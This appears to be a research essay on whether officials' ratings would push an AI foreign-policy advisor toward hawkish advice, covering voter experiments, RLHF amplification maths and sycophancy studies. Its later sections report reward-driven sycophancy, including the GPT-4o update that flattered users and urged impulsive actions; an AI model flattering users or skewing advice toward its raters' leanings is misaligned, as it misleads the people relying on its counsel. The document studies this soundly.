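In spring 2021 Friedman asked 1,000 American adults to rate invented presidential candidates. Each candidate's short profile gave a randomly chosen party, gender and record of experience, followed by five foreign-policy positions. Friedman drew these positions at random from a list of 52, which had a hawkish and a dovish position on each of 26 issues. The list is in his supplement, *Issues, Images, and the Politics of Foreign Policy* (2023), and includes defending Taiwan with US troops, relations with Cuba and the torture of captured terrorists. On North Korea, the hawkish position was that negotiating would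 only reward bad behaviour, while the dovish one was that it would improve the chances of disarmament.

Respondents answered two questions about strength on four-point scales: how likely the candidate was to promote US interests vigorously, and how likely the candidate was to back down when America's adversaries issued a challenge. Friedman reversed the second score and averaged the two. Respondents also rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed with the candidate's positions.

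Each additional hawkish position raised perceived strength by 0.08 points on average. Candidates with five hawkish positions scored 0.41 points higher than candidates with five dovish ones, or about 0.6 standard deviations. Belonging to the respondent's own party raised perceived strength by 0.11 points. Agreement with the positions hardly changed as the number of hawkish ones increased.

Candidates who would keep US troops in Afghanistan, for example, scored 0.20 points higher on strength than candidates who would withdraw them, and 0.30 points lower on agreement, although the second difference could be due to chance. The hawkish position raised perceived strength on all 26 issues. The result also held among Democrats and Republicans, men and women, and people who knew a lot or a little about foreign policy. It did not hold among Black respondents, but they made up only 13 per cent of the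 sample, too few for a firm conclusion.

Part of the result may come from the way Friedman measured strength. He counted unwillingness to compromise as hawkish, then asked respondents whether the candidate was likely to back down. Someone who had just read that a candidate refuses to negotiate with North Korea could answer that question without forming any wider impression of the candidate's character. Friedman also did not ask respondents whom they would vote for, so a leader might look stronger without gaining votes.

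#### The elections

Friedman's analysis of real elections helps with both problems. He used the answers of 8,480 people to the American National Election Studies, a long-running series of voter surveys. In every presidential election year since 1980, respondents have used the same seven-point scale to show whether they want to raise or cut defence spending and where they think each candidate stands. Until 2008 they also rated how well "strong leader" or similar descriptions of character fitted each candidate. In almost every election the median voter wanted to keep spending as it was.

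When people saw a difference between the two candidates on defence spending, they rated the more hawkish one 0.34 points stronger on a four-point scale. Much of that gap reflects party loyalty and other influences. After Friedman controlled for party, ideology, the voter's own view of defence spending and several other factors, a typical difference between the candidates' positions changed perceived strength by only 0.07 points, about a seventh of the effect of a typical difference in partisanship. The effect was small but very unlikely to be due to chance.

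In Friedman's supplement, which rates each candidate separately, voters gave credit to candidates they expected to spend more on the military and marked down those they expected to spend less. Voters in these surveys thought worse of the leadership of candidates who seemed likely to cut military spending, even with their own views on spending held constant.

Hawkish candidates also won more votes. Among the 5,529 people in the supplement's figures who voted for one of the two main candidates, each extra point of difference on defence spending raised the odds of voting for the hawk by about 13 per cent, or about three percentage points in an even race. Friedman calls this the hawk's advantage, and it accounts for how closely each candidate's position matched the voter's own.

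Friedman used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the advantage came from looking strong. This method estimates how far the vote would shift if a hawkish position changed only voters' view of the candidate's strength. The estimate was 49 per cent of the advantage, but the 95 per cent interval ran from 24 to 242 per cent. A figure above 100 per cent would mean that looking strong helped hawks by more than their whole advantage, while something else about being hawkish lost them votes. The trait with the next largest share, whether the candidate "cares about people like me," accounted for 7 per cent. When Friedman added questions on Soviet relations, Central America and the use of force, the share for strength was 47 per cent, with an interval from 28 to 158 per cent.

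The interval is wide, and the method assumes that nothing outside the model affects both perceived strength and the vote, which is impossible to verify with surveys. People who have already chosen a candidate for some other reason may then call that candidate strong, and controlling for party removes only some of this problem. The experiment is better evidence that hawkish policies make leaders look strong, but the election data are the only evidence here that looking strong wins votes.

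The same figures give a rough idea of how far image could pull a candidate away from what voters want. One point of agreement on defence spending had about four times the weight of one point of hawkishness (0.529 against 0.125 in the model of the vote). A candidate who moves one point towards higher spending gains agreement with voters who want more and loses it with voters who want less. If the two groups are equal, these effects cancel out, leaving only the gain in image. If the share wanting less exceeds the share wanting more by about 24 percentage points, the loss of agreement cancels that gain. Taken at face value, this means a move towards toughness gains votes until about 62 per cent of voters would rather go the other way. That would push leaders noticeably past the median voter, but it would not make every tough policy win votes.

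#### Kennedy in 1960

John F. Kennedy promised a military build-up in his 1960 campaign, although only 22 per cent of voters told Gallup that the country was spending too little on defence. Friedman went through the campaign's records to find out why. Kennedy's advisers thought foreign policy was his greatest weakness against Richard Nixon, who had been vice president for eight years and had a reputation for being tough on communism. George Belknap, who analysed public opinion for the campaign, warned that Nixon might be able to make "toughness-softness" the crucial difference between them.

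The advisers tried to solve this by improving Kennedy's image rather than by finding out which policies voters wanted. Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist who advised Kennedy on opinion research, wrote that particular positions would not directly affect many votes, and that Kennedy's main aim on foreign affairs should be "to enhance his image." Higher defence spending suited this aim because Nixon could not match it without disowning President Eisenhower's long effort to hold military spending down. Louis Harris, Kennedy's pollster, was pleased that the issue put Nixon on the defensive.

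Arthur Schlesinger, the historian who had proposed the strategy, warned that it would fail if the Republicans chose Nelson Rockefeller instead. Rockefeller was free to promise a build-up of his own. Both candidates would then have offered a policy that most voters had not asked for.

Kennedy won the popular vote by less than 0.2 percentage points, so it is impossible to tell whether the promise helped him. The rough rule from the later surveys suggests that such an unpopular position should have lost him votes, unless many people in 1960 had no firm view of defence spending or gave more weight to image. The records are better evidence of what his advisers believed, which was that voters would reward a tough policy for what it implied about Kennedy. They chose the policy for that reason. That belief, even if wrong, would be enough for the conjecture about officials' ratings.

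### When compromise is cheap

Most of this evidence comes from experiments in which American voters read a few sentences about invented leaders. Respondents have no other source of news about the crisis and no relatives fighting in it. Levy and colleagues also didn't say how the fighting went, so the 53 per cent approval they found for a president who followed through doesn't reflect casualties or the war's outcome. Approval could be very different after a year of fighting. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, point out that Tomz had shown that leaders lose approval for empty threats but hadn't compared that loss with the loss from going to war. They measured approval for every possible outcome of a crisis, including war, because a leader deciding whether to back down needs to know both.

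There is less evidence from outside the United States. Friedman suggests that Boris Johnson's campaign for Brexit may have worked similarly, by showing that Johnson would put Britain first, but Friedman did not test this. The British interviews show only that politicians expected voters to dislike empty threats. Countries where a recent war went badly, or where a stronger neighbour makes tough talk dangerous, may reward quite different qualities in a leader.

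Even American voters don't always prefer a leader who refuses to compromise. In a survey experiment, Gottfried and Trager's *A Preference for War* found that approval in certain conflicts depends on whether the settlement seems fair. A president who wants to be popular should therefore prefer an equitable division of whatever is in dispute, and take risks only to avoid a worse one. But aggressive language from the foreign leader raised the approval a president could expect from war and lowered the value of compromise. Political pressure to be tough may therefore be weak in a quiet dispute over fishing rights and much stronger once the rival's president has insulted the country on television, even if the stakes and the military balance are the same.

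A leader's reputation also matters. Americans say that "only Nixon could go to China," because Nixon's record as an anti-communist protected him from the charge of weakness when he visited Beijing in 1972. *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (Mattes and Weeks, 2019) tested the saying in survey experiments and found that hawks are better placed at home than doves to begin a reconciliation with an enemy. Hawks who regularly made peace would soon lose this advantage, because voters would stop thinking of them as hawks. The historical evidence is mixed, with some studies finding that leaders act against type and others finding that hawks and doves mostly do what their labels suggest (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, *The Ratification Premium*, 2018).

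Kreps and colleagues find that dovish presidents face a credibility gap on arms control, because voters have reason to wonder whether a president who always favours arms reductions would notice a bad treaty. A dovish president can close the gap by winning the endorsement of better-informed politicians, but may have to make concessions elsewhere to get their support.

Known hawks have an advantage in making peace, which counts against the simplest version of the conjecture, in which every leader loses support for every mild choice. A president with a hawkish reputation can accept the memo that recommends a private channel and a joint inquiry at little political risk, while a president whom voters already suspect of softness would risk more by making the same decision. If officials' ratings follow their leader's political risks, they could rate the same memo higher under the hawk than under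 the dove.

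## Would officials rate tougher advice more highly?

No published study appears to have asked national-security officials to rate pieces of advice that differ only in toughness. Research on related questions suggests that whether officials favour tougher or milder advice would depend on the official and the situation.

One reason to doubt that officials would favor tougher advice is that a career analyst at the Pentagon seems to have nothing to lose by preferring a memo that recommends talks. The analyst never faces voters, and the rating isn't public.

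Political pressure could still affect the analyst's rating. The rating might leak, or a congressional committee might ask to see it, so the analyst may want to have approved advice that will be easy to defend if the crisis goes badly. Superiors who answer to voters may resent an analyst who favours the mild course. Even without pressure, the analyst may lean towards tough advice if national-security careers attract people who already favour force.

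### Private answers and public opinion

The best evidence that voters can influence private judgements comes from experiments on politicians and officials. In *Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies*, Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo (2019) described a crisis to current and former members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament. In the scenario, ten armed terrorists had come through a tunnel from Lebanon to take hostages, and some had escaped back across the border. The government was considering an attack on terrorist bases there, and the security establishment was divided. Half the members read that more than 75 per cent of voters wanted the attack, and the other half read that the same share opposed it.

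Members were more willing to use force when the public favoured it, and they expected defying public opinion to do heavy political damage. The study's supplement, *Supplementary Information for "Public Opinion and Decisions about Military Force in Democracies"*, reports that the researchers found contact details for 288 current and former members and promised them anonymity. Of the 87 who replied, about three-quarters had already left parliament. The polls still affected their answers, which suggests that privacy alone does not keep voters' views out of an official's judgement.

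Members who gave weight to the polls may still have been judging the attack on its merits, though. In the story, opponents warned that the attack would escalate into a large-scale conflict, and a democracy has trouble sustaining a war that most voters oppose.

Career officials respond to the public too. *Soldiers, Pollsters, and International Crises* (Lin-Greenberg 2022) reports a survey experiment on US military officers, who advise on the use of force but never face voters. The officers were less likely to recommend force when the public opposed it. Lin-Greenberg suggests that unelected officials may follow public opinion out of civic duty or because doing so benefits their institutions.

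In *Atomic Responsiveness* (2025), Smetana, Sukin, Herzog and Vranka asked similar questions about nuclear weapons, surveying British parliamentarians and people in policy jobs in the American and British governments. They varied how strongly the public supported a nuclear strike. High public support made participants notably more willing to endorse using nuclear weapons first against a country that has none. The effect was weaker when the strike was retaliation for a nuclear attack. Public support also changed participants' beliefs about whether their national leaders would be willing to order a strike. Some participants were sitting MPs, who face voters, unlike the government employees.

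These experiments largely answer the objection that private ratings would be free of politics. They don't show that politics would raise the ratings of tougher advice, because each experiment varied public support for one particular action. If voters opposed sending warships through the strait, an official who followed public opinion would give the tougher memo a lower rating.

In a real crisis, officials often have to guess what voters think, and they guess badly. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared the guesses of 4,852 foreign-policy professionals with the views of 13,687 American adults, using surveys from 2004 to 2024. The professionals worked in government, Congress, think tanks, universities, the media and interest groups. They consistently thought the public was more isolationist than it was.

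One experiment in the study concerned a possible American intervention in Africa, where one country had invaded a weaker neighbour and was killing civilians. The professionals underestimated public support for sending American forces by 43 percentage points when NATO backed the intervention, and by 28 points when NATO opposed it. An official who made the same mistake and wanted to please voters would mark down a memo that recommended intervening. Kertzer and colleagues also cite researchers who argue that the Clinton administration withdrew from Somalia in 1993 because officials presumed the public would turn against the mission. Polls at the time showed Americans were more willing to stay than the White House assumed.

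This mistake counts against the conjecture, but only in some crises. An official can believe both that voters oppose joining a distant war and that they would punish a president who let a rival keep one of the country's ships. The British politicians in Tomz's earlier survey expected voters to judge a prime minister harshly for making an empty threat. Officials may therefore overestimate the political risk of intervening abroad and still fear being called weak when a rival challenges their own country.

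### Advice that is easy to defend

Officials who expect to answer for their judgements have to think about blame. Suppose an official believes that talks and a show of force each have a 30 per cent chance of failing. The official expects 10 units of blame for backing talks that fail, but only 6 for backing a show of force that fails, because at least the government would have tried to stop the rival. The expected blame is 3 units for a memo recommending talks and 1.8 for one recommending a show of force. The two memos would look equally safe to the official only if the chance of talks failing fell to 18 per cent.

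Under different assumptions, the same official would see talks as safer. For example, if a failed show of force led to a war and brought 15 units of blame, the expected blame for the tougher memo would be 4.5 units. Nobody seems to have measured how much of each kind of blame officials expect.

History has examples of both. Jost and colleagues recount that in 1965 President Lyndon Johnson excluded his vice president, Hubert Humphrey, from deliberations on Vietnam after Humphrey opposed escalation inside the government, where voters could not hear him. By contrast, Malis (2024) notes in *Foreign Policy Appointments* that analysts often name wars after the officials they associate with them, such as "McNamara's War" for Vietnam, after the defence secretary, and "Hillary's War" for Libya, after Hillary Clinton, then secretary of state.

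Officials may be blamed for a war only years after the decision, once it has clearly gone badly, but Humphrey was shut out while the decisions were still being made. An official who cares most about staying involved in decisions would therefore have a reason to rate the tougher memo higher when the leader already favours escalation, and the milder one higher when the leader wants to avoid a war.

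In accounts that Malis describes, a well-chosen appointee also gives a leader political cover against the charge of being weak on defence. He cites experiments showing that appointees' public statements can change how people judge a leader's foreign policy. An official chosen to provide this cover has to look tough, and may hesitate to approve a mild memo if the rating could become public.

An official might even use the AI advisor to defend a decision, by pointing out at a hearing that it had recommended the same course. Such an official would rate advice highly if it would sound good there. Whether that means tough advice depends on what the hearing is about. A committee investigating a second seizure would look for officials who had ignored the danger, but one investigating a disastrous war would look for officials who had encouraged it.

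### The people who do the rating

A rater's own beliefs could matter more than any pressure. The best evidence is a dataset that Jost and colleagues built from records of 2,685 meetings between 1947 and 1988 at which American presidents discussed foreign policy with their advisers. Most of the meetings were informal, and the rest were National Security Council sessions.

Jost and colleagues estimated how hawkish each of the 1,134 speakers was without relying on what they said in the meetings. If they had classified people as hawks for recommending force, a finding that hawks recommend force would have been circular. Instead, they trained a statistical model on Cold War surveys of American foreign-policy leaders, which included 15 questions on matters such as using force to contain communism. The model predicted the answers from details such as party, education, and military or diplomatic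 experience. They then applied it to the speakers' biographies, which gives only a rough estimate for any one person.

Advisers at the 80th percentile of hawkishness were 72 per cent more likely than those at the 20th to recommend coercion or conflict with an adversary. Hawks and doves also described problems differently. Within an administration, the expected share of words about diplomacy was about three-quarters lower for the most hawkish speaker than for the least hawkish.

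The advisers' views were also associated with what presidents decided. The researchers identified 950 decisions about adversaries, of which 702 were conflictual, ranging from making threats to using force. With other factors held constant, the predicted number of conflictual decisions in a meeting rose from 0.13 with the least hawkish advice to 0.41 with the most hawkish. The president's own hawkishness made almost no difference, although eight presidents are too few to be sure of that.

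The study covers what advisers recommended, not how they would have rated other people's memos. Still, raters who often recommend force would probably favour the tougher memo, and dovish raters the milder one, so the overall lean would depend on the mix. Suppose hawks pick the tougher memo in 65 of 100 pairs matched for quality, and doves pick it in 40. With equal numbers of hawks and doves, the tougher memo would be chosen about 52 times in 100. If four-fifths of the raters were hawks, it would be chosen 60 times.

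It is unclear how hawkish a developer's mix of raters would be. Chairmen of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the president's senior military advisers, were generally more hawkish than secretaries of state. A 10-point rise in the Defense Department's share of participants in a meeting was also associated with about 17 per cent more conflictual decisions, even if the advisers were no more hawkish by the study's measure. This suggests that defence officials alone would favour tougher advice more than a group of defence and diplomatic officials would. But hawkishness varied at least five times as much within administrations as between them, so even one president's team would include both more and less hawkish raters.

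There is some evidence that leaders choose hawks for the most senior posts. Malis built a mathematical model of a leader who picks an adviser knowing that the choice will affect the advice, the voters and the country's adversaries. In the model, leaders never pick an adviser with a dovish bias. Leaders of both hawkish and dovish parties pick one with a hawkish bias if they care enough about deterring foreign aggression, because an adversary will expect that adviser to recommend a response.

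Malis compared these predictions with appointments in 58 countries from 1963 to 2021. Leaders from dovish parties were more likely to appoint hawkish defence ministers than leaders from hawkish parties were to appoint dovish ones. They were also more than twice as likely to choose somebody from another party or no party. The evidence is descriptive, and it covers ministers rather than the staff who would do most of the rating. But it suggests that defence ministers may lean towards toughness even when the government does not.

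If selection is the cause, making ratings private would not remove the lean, because the raters would be giving their honest opinion. Nor would it remove the errors of judgement that Kahneman and Renshon describe. In *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (2022), Kertzer, Holmes, LeVeck and Wayne ran three large experiments to test whether groups correct biases such as reactive devaluation, the tendency to think less of an offer because an adversary made it. Groups were as prone to the biases as individuals, whether one member had the final say or all decided as equals, and diverse groups did no better than uniform ones. An office that rated memos together would therefore probably keep these biases. If the rival in the strait suggested a joint inquiry, for example, the whole office might think less of a memo that had recommended one.

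### Which officials, and in which crises

The records of presidential meetings also give a reason to doubt that officials just follow their superiors. Jost and colleagues examined a sample of 270 meetings in detail and found some form of debate in 64 per cent of them. Advisers dissented more often when they were substantially more or less hawkish than the president, and under hawkish presidents they tended to raise hawkish themes less. The records can't show what people such as Humphrey would have said in the meetings they missed, but those who attended did not generally tell the president what he wanted to hear. If they were willing to disagree with him in person, they might also be willing to approve a mild memo in private.

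Some officials would have a political reason to favor advice to back down. If a president has threatened force and regrets it, aides who know how readily the voters in Levy and colleagues' experiment accepted a justified retreat should give high marks to a memo that supplies the justification. They would be trying to protect the president from looking weak, the same motive that, under the conjecture, would lead them to prefer tougher advice.

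The officials most likely to prefer tougher advice are political appointees who expect others to see their ratings, when a rival has openly challenged the country and voters already suspect their leader of softness. Officials in offices staffed mainly by hawks are also likely to prefer it, whether or not anyone will see their ratings. Those least likely to prefer it are career analysts with mixed views who rate advice anonymously, on a dispute few voters have heard of. Officials may prefer milder advice when polls show strong opposition to force, a recent war has gone badly, or their leader is looking for a way out.

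Some of these cases would be hard to interpret. If the leader has already threatened the rival, officials may prefer the tougher memo because they fear the political damage of backing down. They may also think that an empty threat would invite further seizures, which is a reason to consider the tougher advice better. A higher rating for the tougher memo in that crisis would therefore be weak evidence that the ratings are flawed.

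### An experiment on officials' ratings

A fairly simple experiment could show whether officials reward toughness and whether being watched makes a difference. Serving officials would judge pairs of memos on invented crises. The memos in each pair would match in quality, length, tone and description of the problem. Beforehand, a panel with equal numbers of hawks and doves would check that the reasoning was equally good and that force was the wiser course in about half the crises.

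The researchers would randomly assign the officials to two groups. They would tell one group that nobody could connect a rating to the person who gave it, and the other that a congressional committee would review the ratings with names attached. To avoid deceiving anyone, they would have to arrange a real review.

How often the anonymous group chose the tougher memo would show whether officials lean towards toughness in private, but only if the pairs were well matched, and the panel might not agree on what counts as equally good advice. The effect of the review is easier to measure. Both groups would see the same pairs, so any flaw in the matching would affect them equally, and a difference between the groups would have to come from the review or from chance.

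If officials preferred the tougher memo about half the time both in private and under review, this link in the conjecture would look weak. If they preferred it 50 per cent of the time in private and 60 per cent under review, they would be responding to the prospect of blame. If they preferred it 60 per cent of the time in both groups, the cause would more likely be their own beliefs or errors of judgement. A questionnaire on the officials' views, like the one behind the Jost dataset, would help to separate these two explanations.

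The experiment would need more participants than most surveys of officials recruit. With 200 officials judging 20 pairs each, the difference between the groups would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points if every choice were independent. But choices by the same official will tend to be similar, and even a modest correlation of 0.1 would widen the margin to about 5 points. With the same correlation and 87 officials, the number of politicians who answered the Knesset survey, the margin would be about 8 points, nearly as large as a shift from 50 to 60 per cent.

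The researchers could also tell some officials that the committee was investigating an attack the government had failed to prevent, and others that it was investigating an intervention that had gone wrong. If officials rated the tougher memo more highly in the first case and less highly in the second, they would be trying to avoid whichever kind of blame seemed more likely, and their ratings would favour toughness only after certain kinds of failure.

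## How would a lean in ratings become a lean in the model?

If officials chose the tougher of two equally good memos 60 per cent of the time, a model trained on their choices could recommend the tougher course far more often than that, because training pushes a model towards the answers with the highest scores. Experiments on sycophancy support this account, although the one that tracked the effect during training found a much smaller change than is mathematically possible.

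### Turning choices into scores

Reward models usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the 1950s that turns the results of paired comparisons into scores. It gives each answer a score, r, and assumes that the difference between two scores determines how often raters prefer one answer to the other:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

P is a probability, and e is a constant, about 2.718. If two answers have the same score, each wins half the time. As A's score rises further above B's, A's chance of winning approaches 100 per cent.

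A developer infers the scores from the raters' choices. If raters choose A over B in a share p of the comparisons, A's score is higher than B's by the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). In the earlier example, an office in which four-fifths of the raters were hawks chose the tougher of two quality-matched memos 60 times in 100. The tougher memo's score would be higher by ln(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.405. This difference is the reward gap between tough and mild advice.

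### Turning scores into advice

The developer next trains the advisor to score highly while staying fairly close to its starting behaviour. Shapira and colleagues write this as a search for the model that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

E[r] − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π_base)

Here π is the trained model, or more exactly the probabilities it gives to all the possible answers to a question, and π_base is the same probabilities before training. E[r] is the average reward of the trained model's answers. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ and is zero if they are identical. β is the optimisation pressure. When β is large, the penalty for moving away from the starting model is small, so training changes the model more to increase the reward.

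The model that best meets this goal takes the starting probability of each answer and multiplies it by e^(βr):

π(answer) = π_base(answer) × e^(βr) / Z

Z is the average of e^(βr) over the starting model's answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one.

Shapira and colleagues use this formula to work out how training changes any behaviour that a developer can measure in an answer. If g is the measure, then:

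(average g after training) − (average g before training) = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z

Cov is the covariance across the starting model's answers. It is positive if answers that show more of the behaviour tend to have a larger exponentiated reward, e^(βr), and negative if they tend to have a smaller one. Z is always positive, so training raises the behaviour exactly when this covariance is positive.

Shapira and colleagues apply this result only to sycophancy, but their proof holds for any bounded measure of behaviour, so it can be extended to hawkish advice. Let g be 1 when a memo recommends the tougher option and 0 otherwise. The average of g is then the share of memos that recommend the tougher option, and training will raise that share if those memos have a higher exponentiated reward on average than the others.

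### What a 60 per cent preference would do

In a simple case, an advisor can recommend either a tougher or a milder course in every crisis, and its tough and mild memos are equally good on the whole. Officials who compare two memos of the same quality choose the tougher one 60 per cent of the time, or with odds of 1.5 to 1. Each unit of pressure therefore multiplies the advisor's odds of giving tough advice by 1.5. An advisor that starts with even odds would reach odds of 1.5^5, or about 7.6 to 1, at pressure 5, and would give tough advice 88 per cent of the time.

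| Share of tough advice before training | Pressure 1 | Pressure 5 | Pressure 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 88% | 98% |
| 5% | 7% | 29% | 75% |

At pressure 1, an advisor that started at 50 per cent would take the tougher line as often as the officials chose it. At higher pressures, it would do so more often than the officials who trained it. Even a slight lean would grow. If an office with equal numbers of hawks and doves chose the tougher memo 52.5 per cent of the time, the advisor would go from 50 per cent to 62 per cent at pressure 5 and to 73 per cent at pressure 10.

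The starting point matters because this kind of training can only reweight answers the model already gives. An advisor that recommended the tougher course once in a thousand memos would still do so less than once in a hundred at pressure 5. Shapira and colleagues make the same point about sycophancy, where a model changes little if it already assigns high probability to the right answer.

Developers commonly use nominally high pressures. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) derives an equivalent formula for two competing answers and reports that the usual settings correspond to pressures of 10 to 100. If 80 per cent of raters preferred one answer, a model that started with no preference would give that answer 99.9999 per cent of the time at pressure 10. The result also covers direct preference optimisation, so omitting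 a separate reward model would not prevent the amplification.

A more accurate reward model would not prevent the lean either. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that the standard training objective can produce a model that misrepresents raters' preferences, even when the reward model represents them perfectly. In extreme cases the minority's preference practically disappears, which they call preference collapse. With no penalty for moving away from the starting model, a 51 per cent majority would be enough to cause it.

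Amplification can be useful when raters disagree only because some of them make mistakes. If tired officials picked the better memo 60 per cent of the time, training would produce an advisor that gave the better advice almost every time. Slocum and colleagues compare this effect to a majority vote, which cancels random errors. But a majority vote does not cancel a lean that most raters share, and training amplifies that lean in the same way.

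### Where the example is too simple

Officials also reward quality, and a large difference in quality would outweigh a lean towards toughness. Suppose the milder memo is so much better argued that officials would choose it 80 per cent of the time if both memos were equally tough. Its quality then adds 1.39 to its reward, more than the 0.405 that toughness adds to the other memo's, so training would still favour the milder memo. If it is only slightly better, and officials would choose it 55 per cent of the time at equal toughness, its quality adds 0.20, which is less than toughness adds. At pressure 10, an advisor that started out recommending the tougher course 50 per cent of the time would then recommend it 89 per cent of the time, even though it is the worse course. A lean of this size would therefore mostly distort advice on close calls, which may be when officials most want advice.

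These figures assume that toughness adds the same amount to the reward in every crisis. They also assume that the reward model learned from unlimited comparisons and that training reaches the best possible model, as Shapira and colleagues' mathematics does. Real training uses limited data and stops earlier. If the officials' ratings had a tenth of the total weight and the other reward signals were neutral about toughness, the advisor would reach only 60 per cent at pressure 10, instead of 98.

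Shapira and colleagues also prove that raters can prefer a behaviour in most comparisons and still give it a lower average reward. Suppose officials choose an ordinary tough memo over a mild one 60 per cent of the time, but one tough memo in ten is so reckless that they choose it only 1 per cent of the time. They would pick the tough memo in 54 per cent of all pairs, but the reckless memos would score so badly that the average reward for tough memos would be slightly lower than for mild ones.

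Very weak training would then make the advisor a little milder. Strong training would first eliminate the reckless memos and then favour the ordinary tough ones, and at pressure 5 the advisor would give tough advice 87 per cent of the time. An agency that saw its advisor stop making wild proposals might not notice that it was also recommending talks less often. Strong training could instead make the advisor milder if a few mild memos were exceptionally good, because it concentrates on the highest scores.

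### Evidence from sycophancy

No one appears to have tested this mechanism on tough advice, so the best evidence comes from research on sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. One user asks whether muscle can turn into fat and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with public reward models trained on human preferences.

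Answers that agreed with the user's false belief had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. The share was similar across three reward models with about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters. Corrections had the higher average reward on the other questions, but training on these reward models would still encourage sycophancy on a large minority of questions.

The researchers then tested whether the reward gap predicted how answers would change under stronger selection for high reward. They used best-of-N sampling, in which a model drafts N answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Raising N strengthens the selection without retraining the model. As N grew, the chosen answers became more sycophantic on questions where the reward gap favoured agreement and less sycophantic where it favoured correction. A model was also more sycophantic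 after full RLHF training than before it.

This suggests a fairly easy check that a developer could do before training an AI advisor, which is to run memos of equal quality through the reward model and see whether the tougher ones score higher. The direction of any gap would be a reasonable guide to which way training would shift the advisor, though not to how far.

An earlier study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2024), examined the human choices themselves. It used GPT-4 to compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and politeness, and tested which features predicted the rater's choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive, but no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. If officials chose the tougher memo 60 per cent of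 the time, their preference would therefore be stronger than any the study found among ordinary raters. If they chose it 56 per cent of the time, an advisor starting at 50 per cent would reach 77 per cent at pressure 5.

Sharma and colleagues also found that stronger optimisation did not always increase sycophancy. When they used best-of-N sampling with the preference model (another name for a reward model) that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2, two kinds of sycophancy fell as N increased. Some kinds rose during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but sycophancy was already present when that stage began. Training on human approval was therefore not the only source of sycophancy, and it might not be the only source of hawkishness in an AI advisor.

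When a user stated a misconception, the preference model favoured a persuasive answer that agreed with the user over a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. When the correction included an explanation, the model usually favoured it, but on the hardest misconceptions it still chose the agreeing answer 45 per cent of the time. Human raters also became less reliable at choosing the truth as the misconceptions got harder. Advice on a crisis is harder to check than any of these claims, so officials may have to rely more on how persuasive a memo seems.

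More recent evidence suggests that ordinary raters prefer agreement less strongly than the early work implied. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three datasets of human choices. In the dataset Sharma and colleagues had used, the preferred answer was more agreeable than its rival in 35.5 per cent of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9 per cent. In a dataset from annotators in five countries, built to capture diverse values, the two figures were almost equal. The preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

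The datasets differed most when users were wrong. On mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, agreeable answers had a 23.4-point advantage in votes from users of a public website that compares chatbots, but a 2.3-point disadvantage in the five-country dataset. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the result depends on who rates the answers and what they are asked to do. A lean found in one agency's ratings might therefore be absent from another's.

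They also warn that a dataset can reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model to agree in general. The same could happen with toughness. If force was the wiser course in most of the crises in the training data, officials could rate every memo on its merits and the model could still learn to favour force everywhere. The fault would then lie in the choice of crises, and questioning the officials about their views would not reveal it.

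Bhattacharjee and colleagues also watched a lean grow during training, using an AI judge in place of human raters. They chose 20 attractive values that seemed likely to encourage agreement, such as supportiveness and social harmony. For each value, they trained one copy of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with a judge that emphasised the value and another with a judge that favoured its opposite. After 10 training steps, the copies trained towards the values inappropriately agreed with users 0.3 percentage points more often than the copies trained towards the opposites. After 1,000 steps, the difference was 2.95 points (39.9 per cent against 36.9 per cent).

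That amplification is real but tiny compared with a rise from 50 to 98 per cent. It was this small even though the researchers had picked values likely to show an effect, and values chosen at random moved the model in both directions. A longer training run might have done more, since the gap was still growing at the end, and so might a more direct reward. For now, the formula is better evidence of which way a lean in the ratings would push an advisor than of how far.

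### The GPT-4o update

Users' approval apparently helped make the April 2025 update to GPT-4o sycophantic, the best-known case of such an effect in a deployed product. OpenAI said the updated model flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

The episode also shows how such a fault can get through testing. The update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations the company used to approve launches measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company overruled them because users who had tried the update liked it. An agency could make the same mistake with an advisor whose toughness officials enjoyed, unless it tested specifically for toughness.

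Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) points out that OpenAI's published guidelines already told its models not to be sycophantic. That written rule was not enough to prevent sycophancy. Hegseth's demand for "objectively truthful responses" could fail in the same way if a supplier's reward signals favoured something else.

The case is weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI changed several things at once. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to refine its training techniques and let more users test models before release. But Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that OpenAI had not published the technical details of its fixes. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the change in the model's behavior came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

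### Agreement or toughness?

Officials' feedback could teach an advisor either sycophancy or a general lean towards toughness, and only its answers to users who are not hawks would distinguish the two. The table shows how often an advisor would recommend the tougher course if it started at 50 per cent, the pressure was 5, and the ratings added 0.3 to the reward for agreement, for toughness, or for each.

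| What the ratings reward | Hawkish user | User who states no view | Dovish user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 82% | 50% | 18% |
| Toughness | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| Both | 95% | 82% | 50% |

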